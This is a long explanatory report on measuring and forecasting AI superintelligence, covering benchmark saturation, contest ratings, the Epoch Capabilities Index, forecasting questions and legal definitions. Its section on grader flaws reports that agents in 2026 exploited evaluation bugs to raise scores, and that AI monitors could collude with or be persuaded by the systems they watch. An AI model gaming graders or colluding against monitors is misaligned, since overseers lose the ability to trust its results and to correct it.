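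The mathematics scores below come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The first two game scores come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and the last two from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the news site EconoTimes (2026).

| Test | Date | Best score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5 per cent | Original 50 problems |
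| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6 per cent | Corrected set of 43 problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5 per cent | Verified by ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2 per cent | Verified by ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7 per cent | ARC Prize's standard set-up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9 per cent | Set-up with OpenAI's own memory features |

The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected it in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections may explain part of the rise, but they are very unlikely to explain most of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

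Less than a year earlier, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the hardest benchmarks were still far beyond the best models. They suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, because a test on which every model scores near zero gives little information about how hard it is.

The last two ARC-AGI-3 scores belong to the same model, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels under OpenAI's. Either set-up is defensible.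 People have a working memory too, and the higher score better describes the product, but the lower score is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, so a system that solves them all has only matched people on that measure. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the two earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", while the third requires a system to adapt to an unfamiliar environment as it plays. The new version tests a skill that the earlier ones missed, which helps find weaknesses but doesn't make it possible to measure ability above the human level.

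Writing harder questions only helps for a while. As the LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models near that level well and others poorly. A test with a wide spread of difficulty covers more models but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisy. Adding questions solves both problems, but people have the most trouble writing and checking the hardest ones.

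### Contests

In a contest, the opponent sets the difficulty, so the test gets harder as the competitors improve. Any contest with a winner can use chess-style ratings, and two systems that both beat every human can still be hundreds of rating points apart.

The website Arena applies this to chatbots by asking people to choose between the answers of two unnamed models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the mid-October ratings in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The top ten general models were rated between 1494 and 1525, so the first should win only about 54 per cent of votes against the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was within the margin of error of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. For building web pages, the gap between first and tenth was 139 points, so the first should win about 69 per cent of votes against the tenth.

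Voters may distinguish models better when they can click on the result and see whether it works. For ordinary questions, the best models may all be good enough that voters choose by style. IT之家 warns that the ratings reflect users' preferences rather than absolute ability. A model could become much better at law or physics without raising its Arena rating if voters couldn't recognize the improvement.

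Other contests need no human judge. Genewein and colleagues suggest adversarial tests, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and loops in which one system sets problems for another to solve. A setter could exploit such a loop by building a problem around an answer it already knows. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two 500-digit prime numbers and ask an opponent to recover them from the product. Recovering the primes is extremely hard, but setting the problem is no evidence of intelligence. The rules would have to make setters find their answers from the same information that solvers receive.

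Ratings also describe a system only relative to its opponents. The best program in a league may still be weak by human standards, so the organisers have to connect the ratings to human ability, perhaps by including weaker systems that people can still compete against. Even then, a rating measures only skill at that contest. The chess program Leela can beat a grandmaster while playing without one of its knights, but it can't write a letter. To measure general ability, a league would need many different kinds of contest, and its organisers would have to decide how much each one counts.

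### Problems nobody has solved

Problems that every expert has failed to solve can test for ability above the human level, because those failures provide the human baseline. Mathematics suits this approach best, because a solver can write a proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. No judge has to follow the argument, but someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, since the software might otherwise accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

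The results AI companies and researchers announced in 2026 are at very different stages of verification. The table draws on Genewein and colleagues, OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

| Result | Reported status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's batch of 722 manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors |
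| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on quantum computers | Proposed proof, written in Lean |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, on hard computing problems | Candidate refutations |
| Cycle double cover conjecture, on covering networks with loops | OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Announced on 20 November; still unchecked three days later |

A verified solution to a problem that many experts had failed to solve is strong evidence of superhuman ability on that problem. But we can't calculate a system's success rate without knowing how many problems it attempted, and a company may publish only the ones its system solved.

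A list of unsolved problems fixed in advance would help. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many still open, and testers could count how many a system solves within a set time and budget. They would have to allow for how much effort people had already put into each problem. Some problems remain open because few people have tried them, and others may have solutions in papers that nobody has connected with them. A system could therefore do well through persistence or a thorough literature search.

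Progress on such a list would also be uneven. A system might solve nothing for four months and then three problems in a week, so it would take a long time to tell whether a change had improved the system. Genewein and colleagues raise this difficulty about open-ended goals in general. They suggest scientific progress as a broader goal that might require general intelligence. Experiments can test a new battery or drug without a human answer key, but only as fast as the battery wears out or the patients recover. Mathematical results can be checked sooner, but they test a narrower skill.

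### Checking answers against one another

Even when nobody knows the right answer, we can sometimes tell that a system has made a mistake because its answers contradict each other. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent chance that a treaty will pass this year and, asked separately, a 50 per cent chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100 per cent, so at least one must be off by 5 percentage points or more, whatever the treaty's real chances are.

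In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested whether models' answers were consistent with each other. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted a sporting record would get worse, which is impossible. The chess result is more interesting because a tester far weaker than the engine could still find its mistakes.

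These checks work in almost any field, but they can only reveal errors. A forecaster who gives every event and its opposite a 50 per cent chance passes the treaty test, even though the forecasts are useless. A developer could also train a system to make its answers agree without making them more accurate. Consistency checks are therefore more useful for catching false claims of superhuman judgement than for measuring how far a system's judgement surpasses people's.

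### Scales that don't stop at the best person

A raw test score depends on the questions as well as the system. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that average accuracy on a dataset is a poor guide to how a model's abilities carry over beyond that dataset. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the questions from that of the system by fixing the scales first.

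Researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and an understanding of other people's minds. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and in a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. For natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3, with an accuracy of 62 per cent. If testers added copies of the hardest questions to the set, its accuracy would drop below 40 per cent but its ability would still be 4.3.

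The levels also help to predict performance on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a question's levels whether a particular model would answer it correctly, then tested the program on benchmarks it had not seen. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 75 per cent of the time on average, where chance would give 50. A language model trained for the same purpose did so 69 per cent of the time, and a method based on the words in the questions did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the scales measure something wider than skill at particular tests, at least for written questions, though they don't cover robots or images.

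In principle, the scales have no top. But Zhou and colleagues define the levels by how many people could answer a question, with roughly one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> succeeding at level *l*:

| Level | Share of people who succeed | Number alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 100 | About 80 million |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | About 800,000 |
| 10 | 1 in a billion | About 8 |
| 11 | 1 in 10 billion | Probably none |

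Above level 10, there is almost nobody for this definition to refer to. Zhou and colleagues also want the levels to work like lengths, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But by their rule of thumb, a thousand times fewer people can answer a question at level 6 than at level 3, and describing that difference as "twice as demanding" is a choice rather than a finding.

In practice, the test reaches its limit sooner because it has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best models of early 2025 already answered many of those. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of scales for the hardest questions, from level 5 to 10 and beyond. Someone would then have to distinguish a question that one person in a million can answer from one that only one in a hundred million can.

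Other scales keep a human ceiling even though their authors had superintelligence in mind. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, scores systems on ten qualities, including planning, memory and economic output. Each raw result *r* becomes a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r - L}{U - L}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1}$$

L is the performance of a strong existing system, and U is a target such as the performance of an expert team. If the existing system does 20 jobs a day and the team does 80, a new system that does 50 is halfway between them and scores 0.5. The score is capped at 1, so a system that does 8,000 jobs a day scores the same as one that does 80. Removing the cap would be easy for a quantity like jobs per day, but harder for a quality mark that can't exceed 100 per cent.

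Testers can grade tasks by algorithmic complexity, without referring to people. Genewein and colleagues point to SuperARC (2026), which extends the ARC puzzles by generating tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity, the program-length measure used in the Legg-Hutter score. Software can write a program and run it, and the system being tested must then work out the rule or predict what comes next. The software can produce as many tasks as testers want, using longer programs for higher levels of complexity.

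A task's complexity doesn't always match its difficulty, though. A short program can encrypt a string of zeros with a secret key, and any system may be unable to predict the output. A thousand random digits have high complexity, but they are easy to copy and contain no rule to find. Useful tasks lie between these extremes, and testers would have to find them by trial and error.

It is also unclear whether such a test measures general ability. In the theory behind AIXI, finding short descriptions is closely linked to predicting well, so the skill should be as general as any. In practice, though, a system might become superb at number sequences and remain poor at running a hospital. Testers could settle this by checking whether systems with higher SuperARC scores also do better on unrelated work, as Zhou and colleagues did with their own scales.

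### One number from many tests

Tests of different difficulty can cover a much wider range together than any of them can alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best fit the known results. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests. If one took tests X and Y and the other took Y and Z, their results on Y connect all three tests.

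The values for two of the benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4, show how saturation works. Epoch calculated the first two rows below, and the others follow from the formula.

| Model's capability | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 150 | 59 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 170 | 88 per cent | 99.4 per cent |
| 180 | 94 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

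Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected ARC-AGI score by 47 percentage points, while going from 170 to 180 raises it by half a point. At that level, errors in the questions would hide any real difference between two models.

Epoch described the index as "saturation-proof" in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and the scale has no maximum. However, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be placed on it, so a system that scored 95 per cent on all 41 benchmarks would not be placed. The index can therefore still work after models saturate any particular benchmark, but only while people keep producing harder ones. The scale also has no mark for human ability, because Epoch defines it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

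To make the numbers easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared an early version of the index with METR's time horizons. The two rose together, and the index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They extended both trends and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A 17-week horizon is hundreds of hours beyond the range in which METR trusts its measurements, so nobody could yet check it even if a model already had that ability.

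A single number also hides differences between models, such as the Claude models' strength in coding and weakness with images. *Domain-specific ECI* describes the separate indices Epoch AI now publishes for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, which let readers see how much a model's position depends on the choice of tests. Epoch's *FAQ* acknowledges that companies may publish only their best results or train towards particular benchmarks. Epoch runs some of the tests itself, which helps with selective reporting but not with training towards benchmarks.

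The index measures general ability better than any one of its parts, but it covers only the kinds of work that the parts cover. The same is true of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on that index in November with a score of 65. The score puts it ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon but doesn't show how far either model is above or below human ability.

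The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time as a possible measure of progress that needs no benchmarks. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in a text. For a loss of L, measured in natural logarithms, it equals e<sup>L</sup>, so a loss of 2 is equivalent to guessing among about 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity can measure a model's improvement even after the model predicts text better than any person, because the answers are in the text itself. But perplexity has a floor, just as the loss does, and it measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes. A model could perfectly predict the next line of a bad proof without being able to write a good proof.

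### Flaws in the grader

A high score is evidence of ability only if the grader rewards the right thing. Genewein and colleagues use the term "Evaluation Problem" for cases where a powerful system searches so widely for a higher score that it finds the grader's bugs and blind spots. Designers build automated graders for the behaviour they expect, so the graders may miss other behaviour. In 2026, groups of agents exploited evaluations in this way.

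The problem gets worse as tasks get harder, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose the grader accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in a thousand. If a tenth of a system's answers are right, 10,000 attempts produce 1,000 correct answers and about 9 accepted wrong ones. On a problem so hard that only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, the same number of attempts produces about 10 accepted wrong answers and, on average, 0.1 correct ones. About 99 per cent of the accepted answers are then wrong, so a system that learns from them would learn mostly from mistakes.

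This affects some of the proposed replacements more than others. A proof checker rarely makes mistakes, though it can have bugs, and human voters are known to favour flattering and confident answers. Automatically generating new tests prevents a system from memorising the answers, but it doesn't help if every new test uses the same faulty grader. Genewein and colleagues regard designing a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence as an unsolved problem. They think a shortage of trustworthy tests could slow AI development, since developers would struggle to tell which changes had improved a system.

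One proposal is to use other AI systems to watch for behaviour that the designers didn't foresee, but these monitors would have to avoid colluding with the systems they watch or being persuaded by them. People can also audit a random sample of accepted answers. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. Auditing a proof in Lean would mainly involve checking that the theorem is the intended one, while checking a new drug might require another clinical trial.

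## Turning a vague claim into a question with an answer

Even with a test that everyone trusts, a forecaster has to decide which result would count as superintelligence, and the wording can move the forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) quotes an analysis by Tom Adamczewski in which both questions are about feasibility. A machine that could do every task could also do every job, so on this reading most of the 69-year gap comes from the wording. Adamczewski combined the two sets of answers into a 20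 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

Better wording would show whether people disagree about AI or about what a word means, but it would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

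### The months after weak AGI

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks how long after the first "weak" AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear. Under the definition that Grilo quotes, an AI is superintelligent if it can do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. The tasks include playing professional football, performing brain surgery, serving food, providing psychotherapy and producing scientific insights worthy of a 2021 Nobel Prize. The AI may build sub-agents for different tasks, such as one robot for football and another for surgery. Nobody could test every task at once, so the AI qualifies if it can already do any given task or can acquire the ability in under seven days.

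This definition requires an AI to match the best person at everything, but not to do better, so an AI could meet it and still fall far short of DeepMind's tens of thousands of experts. An AI that cured most cancers but couldn't play football would fail, perhaps only because good enough robot legs didn't exist yet.

The rule for judging the question is much looser. Dagon, a forum commenter who debated the question with Grilo, quotes the rule as "widespread media and historical consensus". Journalists are unlikely to check whether an AI can learn brain surgery in a week, and historians might agree on a date only years later. Metaculus has scheduled the question to resolve in 2200.

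Copies of casens's page and of Metaculus' question lists show how the forecast has moved:

| Copy | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 141.6 months | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8.2 to 120 months | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.6 months | 9.5 to 135 months | 332 |
| October 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.5 to 117 months | 357 |

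(The spread for October 2025 comes from a slightly later copy, with a median of 32.8.) The median fell by 14 months in two years, a small change compared with the uncertainty. The middle half of the latest forecast still runs from nine months to nearly ten years. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 12.1 per cent chance of more than fifty years, up from 10.7 per cent the previous November, even though the median had dropped by a year.

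Adding the median gap of 28.1 months to the median date for weak AGI doesn't give a reliable date for superintelligence. The latest list from Metaculus has a median of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI, so the sum is early January 2030. But the same list gives 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system", a lower bar that any superintelligence of this kind should clear. The dates conflict partly because medians don't add. Both forecasts allow for very long delays, so the median of the total is probably later than the sum of the medians. The questions also drew different groups of forecasters, about 1,800 for weak AGI and 357 for the gap.

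As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the gap also depends on the starting date. If superintelligence arrived in January 2030, the answer would be 48 months for someone who dates weak AGI to January 2026 and 24 months for someone who dates it to January 2028. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that, because of this, the question might never resolve cleanly even if everybody agreed that superintelligence existed.

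Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that the question would not resolve by the end of 2028, and suspected that people refused because they didn't really believe in short timelines. Another commenter argued that someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone can't enjoy the winnings. He suggested that Grilo pay first and get his money back with a profit if the world still exists in 2029. Grilo replied that a later deadline could compensate for some of the risk. If superintelligence has a 60 per cent chance of arriving before the deadline, and winners collect in 80 per cent of those cases, the expected profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 8 per cent of the stake. A later deadline doesn't help a bettor who is nearly certain of disaster, so a refusal to bet is weak evidence of what somebody believes.

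### A bundle of tests

Metaculus defines weak AGI by four tests that a single system must pass: a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person, a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The criteria for the "general AI system", reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, are harder. They include a two-hour conversation with judges trying to unmask the machine, a score of at least 90 per cent on a broad exam, the assembly of a model Ferrari from written instructions, and a programming test.

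Bundles of tests are easy to check, and a system that passed four such different tests without special preparation would probably be good at many other things. That inference is weaker if developers train for the tests, which they are more likely to do once the list is published. In a small market on the prediction site Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable applying the term AGI to the system that eventually passes.

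A very capable system can also fail to meet a bundle of criteria because of a detail in one of them. Metaculus's SAT criterion limits how many SAT exams the system may have seen in training. A commenter on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* wrote that developers probably train on SAT questions anyway and won't remove them to satisfy Metaculus.

The last test to be passed sets the date for the whole bundle. If a system passed the conversation, the exam and the programming test in 2027 but no robot could build the Ferrari until 2031, the date of "general AI" would be 2031. A forecast of that date may therefore mostly be a forecast of robot dexterity. A bundle for superintelligence would have the same problem, and it would include more tests that could delay the date.

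### A vote

One Manifold user relies on polls instead of criteria. A monthly poll asks the site's users whether weak AGI exists, specifying only that the system needn't handle physical objects. A second poll asks about superintelligence in nearly the same words. A Manifold market takes bets on whether a majority will answer yes to the second poll within six months of a majority answering yes to the first. The market's creator considers this more scientific than criteria one person chose arbitrarily. When the market opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI had already arrived.

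A vote can't fail on a technicality like the SAT rule, and it reflects what people mean by a word. But that meaning can change even if the machines don't. A month of excited headlines could produce a majority for superintelligence, and users who had grown used to remarkable machines might not vote for one that qualified. Under the creator's rules, the market resolves to yes if a majority recognises superintelligence before AGI.

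The Forecasting Research Institute defines an AGI for its expert panel as a system that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It asks for the chance that most panellists will one day agree that such a system exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median chance of 80 per cent that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

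Panellists who share a definition are better judges than a website's users, but this panel voted on AGI, not superintelligence. A system that barely met the definition could still do worse than one in ten professionals in every occupation. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* nevertheless presents the panel's views as a forecast of superintelligence, a word it uses interchangeably with AGI.

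### A ladder of milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, divides the path to superintelligence into steps. An "automated coder" could do all the coding at an AI company as well as the company's staff. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI", several steps later, is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence's lead over the best human has to be twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

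Chess ratings show how that last rule would work. If the median professional had a rating of 2500 and the best player 2850, a superintelligent player would need a rating of 3550 (2850 + 2 × 350). With a 700-point lead, its expected score against the best human would be about 98 per cent. Few other fields have a scale for measuring such gaps, so the rule would be hard to apply to surgery or diplomacy.

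A ladder of milestones lets forecasters revise their predictions before the final event. If the automated coder arrives five years later than expected, they can change their dates for everything above it. But the ladder assumes that abilities come in a certain order, with AI research early. A system that learned mostly in hospitals might become superhuman at medicine while still a mediocre programmer. An automated coder could also arrive years before the next milestone if progress depended on slow experiments.

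Forecasts of even a well-defined step are still very uncertain. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland used two models to predict when a "superhuman coder", an earlier version of this milestone, would arrive. In April 2025, the models' median years were 2027 and 2028. A revision in May moved them to 2029 and 2030, and the second model's 80 per cent range ran from 2026 to 2095. Three professional forecasters had given 2033, after considering factors outside the models.

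### A score above a line

Chojecki wants superintelligence to follow from measurements. He combines his ten scores in a weighted geometric mean and adds a coefficient, κ (kappa), for how much a system's capability grows per unit of resources that it decides to use. To find out whether a system has really improved itself, he compares it with a frozen copy:

$$\Delta C = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})_{\text{revised}} - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})_{\text{frozen}}$$

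Suppose a system scores 60, rewrites part of its own workflow and then scores 70. If the frozen copy went from 60 to 64 over the same period, perhaps because the websites in the test became easier to use, only 6 of the 10 points gained should be attributed to the rewriting. Chojecki also measures how much of the change was the system's own work. If the system thought of the change itself (1), made 90 per cent of the edits (0.9) and ran half of the checks (0.5), its autonomy score would be 0.8, the average of the three.

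This turns "self-improving" into something a sceptic could test. Chojecki then proves that, under certain conditions, a system at his third level that improves fast enough will eventually outperform people at any task. The proof doesn't show that any real system would meet those conditions for long enough, and they would fail if research got harder faster than AI got better.

A score also gives little information about abilities the test designers left out. A system could pass every threshold on web tasks and software while being useless in a courtroom. On the other hand, an ASI without a robot body might score zero for embodiment, which would make an ordinary geometric mean of its scores zero.

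Measurement error makes the date of the first pass too early. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, a system's true score is 0.79, and the standard error is 0.02. The system then has a 31 per cent chance of passing on any one attempt. If testers try five equally good systems, the chance that at least one passes is about 84 per cent. Chojecki reports a confidence interval with each score, so a stricter rule could require the whole interval to lie above the threshold.

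### An effect on the world

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies whether AI could take over the world, disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. In Planned Obsolescence, she proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone that would be harder to argue about. AI systems and their robots would reach it if they could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

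At first, the systems would have to maintain power plants and data centers. They might make more copies of themselves by writing more efficient code, but eventually they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build new power plants. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years, and probably will within ten.

The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still did the physical work at power stations, a brilliant AI might be unable to build robots quickly enough to replace them. Cotra thinks this dependence on deployment is an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work within a couple of years of being able to. Someone who doesn't expect this disagrees with her about the future, not just about a definition.

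But a society can keep itself going without being superintelligent, as human societies do. Cotra replies that growing for long enough would require new science far beyond the human frontier. That is a reason to expect superintelligence at some point after the milestone, though not immediately. The milestone is also hard to judge from outside, because nobody can test it by removing all the people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still help occasionally, and no one knows whether the AI could manage without them.

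Economic growth is much easier to measure. Forecasters on Metaculus expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI, with a middle range of 3.4 to 11.6 per cent. Only 35 people have answered, however. At 7.4 per cent, the economy would double in under ten years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent.

If economic growth is the test for superintelligence, the threshold has to be higher, or last longer, than growth that has happened without it. The world economy grew by about 6 per cent in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic, and China's grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades. Growth could stay low even after superintelligence arrived, if regulators were slow to approve its inventions or a company kept it for its own use. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* also requires the superintelligence to be "directly responsible"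 for major social, political or environmental change. That excludes an ordinary boom, but whoever resolves the question then has to decide whether the superintelligence caused the change.

### People who use AI themselves

All these comparisons with people become harder once people use AI in their own work. Suppose a team of chemists would need five years to design a catalyst with the tools of 2020, but six months with the AI of 2030. An AI that needs five months working alone would be twelve times as fast as the team with 2020 tools, but only 1.2 times as fast as the team with 2030 AI.

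A forecaster can compare AI with people who work without it, with people who use the tools of a fixed year, or with people who use the best AI available. DeepMind's 2010 rule makes the second comparison. Metaculus's superintelligence question fixes the list of tasks at 2021 but doesn't specify which tools the best humans may use. The third comparison sets the highest standard and is similar to the obsolescence test that Genewein and colleagues declined to adopt.

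Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, chose unaided people for a prediction about forecasting itself, asking whether AI will clearly outperform trained humans "working without AI assistance" at predicting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. The criterion also mentions the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. For n events it is:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

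Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, while someone who gives each of ten events an 80 per cent chance scores 0.16 if eight of them happen. The score also depends on how predictable the events were, which is why Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that we can only rank forecasters against one another, and that the ranking should include groups whose ability we already understand. In May 2026, the best AI forecasters appeared to be approaching the combined forecast of Metaculus's users, but Metaculus's professional forecasters were still well ahead.

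But people who work without AI may soon be hard to find. Khoja's criterion also allows a comparison with platforms such as Metaculus, where forecasters can consult a chatbot before they answer. Testers could pay specialists to work offline, but people who have used AI every day for five years may have become worse at working without it, and beating them would then prove less. Testers could preserve a baseline by recording human performance now, on tasks they keep secret.

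### The word in official texts

Laws need a more settled definition of superintelligence than forecasts do, because companies have to know whether a law applies to them. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended surroundings, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and may be able to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control. An AI also qualifies if somebody could easily modify it to have all three characteristics.

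This definition's ability requirement is closer to most definitions of AGI than to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because matching people at most tasks is enough. The third characteristic concerns danger, so a system that surpassed every human organisation but could not alter itself would fall outside the definition. The words "may" and "could" also leave a court with a lot to decide.

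The bill requires developers to submit a system for evaluation if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it meets this definition. The threshold is practical because a company can calculate the number of operations from its own records. But it measures computing rather than ability, so it could miss a very capable system trained with better algorithms and include a poor one whose training was wasteful.

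An executive order in September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents but kept the old meaning, so it doesn't help clarify the term. On the same day, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so no legal penalty depends on what the term means in it.

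### "AI will be superhuman at science by 2030"

The claim "AI will be better than people at science by 2030" leaves open which sciences it covers, which people the AI has to beat, and whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2030. Suppose a group of universities sets the deadline at 31 December 2030 and publishes five questions in early 2027. Each concerns a single AI system that gets no human help after it receives the task. The human competitors may use any software released before 2022.

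| Area | The answer is yes if the system | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Settles 20 of 50 listed open problems within 60 days, with proofs that software can check | At least three published attempts at each problem have failed |
| Papers | Writes the better paper in at least 70 of 100 pairs, according to referees who don't know the authors | Leading research groups, given the same questions |
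| Prediction | Forecasts the results of 500 unpublished experiments with a Brier score at least a third lower | Specialists in each field |
| Laboratory work | Wins at least 15 of 20 year-long contests to design an enzyme or material | Specialist teams with the same budget |
| New concepts | Introduces a concept that 50 independent groups use in published research | Few scientists ever do this |

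Forecasters need to ask separately whether AI can find a mathematical result and whether it can explain that result in a paper. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews an earlier prediction that AI would write a publishable mathematics or computer science paper from scratch. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper, so it was unclear whether the prediction had come true. A prediction that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad was easier to judge because several systems got full marks.

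The prediction question requires the fewest resources of the five, and its answers can be checked against what happens, so no referee has to understand the system's reasoning. The laboratory contests need a winning margin because luck affects the results. Two equally good sides would each have about a 2 per cent chance of winning 15 or more out of 20. An independent laboratory would measure the products, and the specification would have to include everything that matters, such as whether the enzyme still works after a month in a warehouse.

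The universities also have to decide what happens if nobody runs a contest. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody pays for the laboratory work, and a 40 per cent chance that the system wins if they do. The right forecast is 20 per cent if an unheld contest counts as a no, and 40 per cent if the universities cancel the question.

The forecast also depends on the rule for combining the answers. If each of the five questions has a 60 per cent chance of a yes and they are independent, the chance of five yeses is about 8 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since a system that writes excellent papers is more likely to predict experiments well. Without independence, the chance of all five could be anything from zero to 60 per cent. Forecasters should therefore estimate that chance directly, or the chance of at least four if the universities decide that four are enough.

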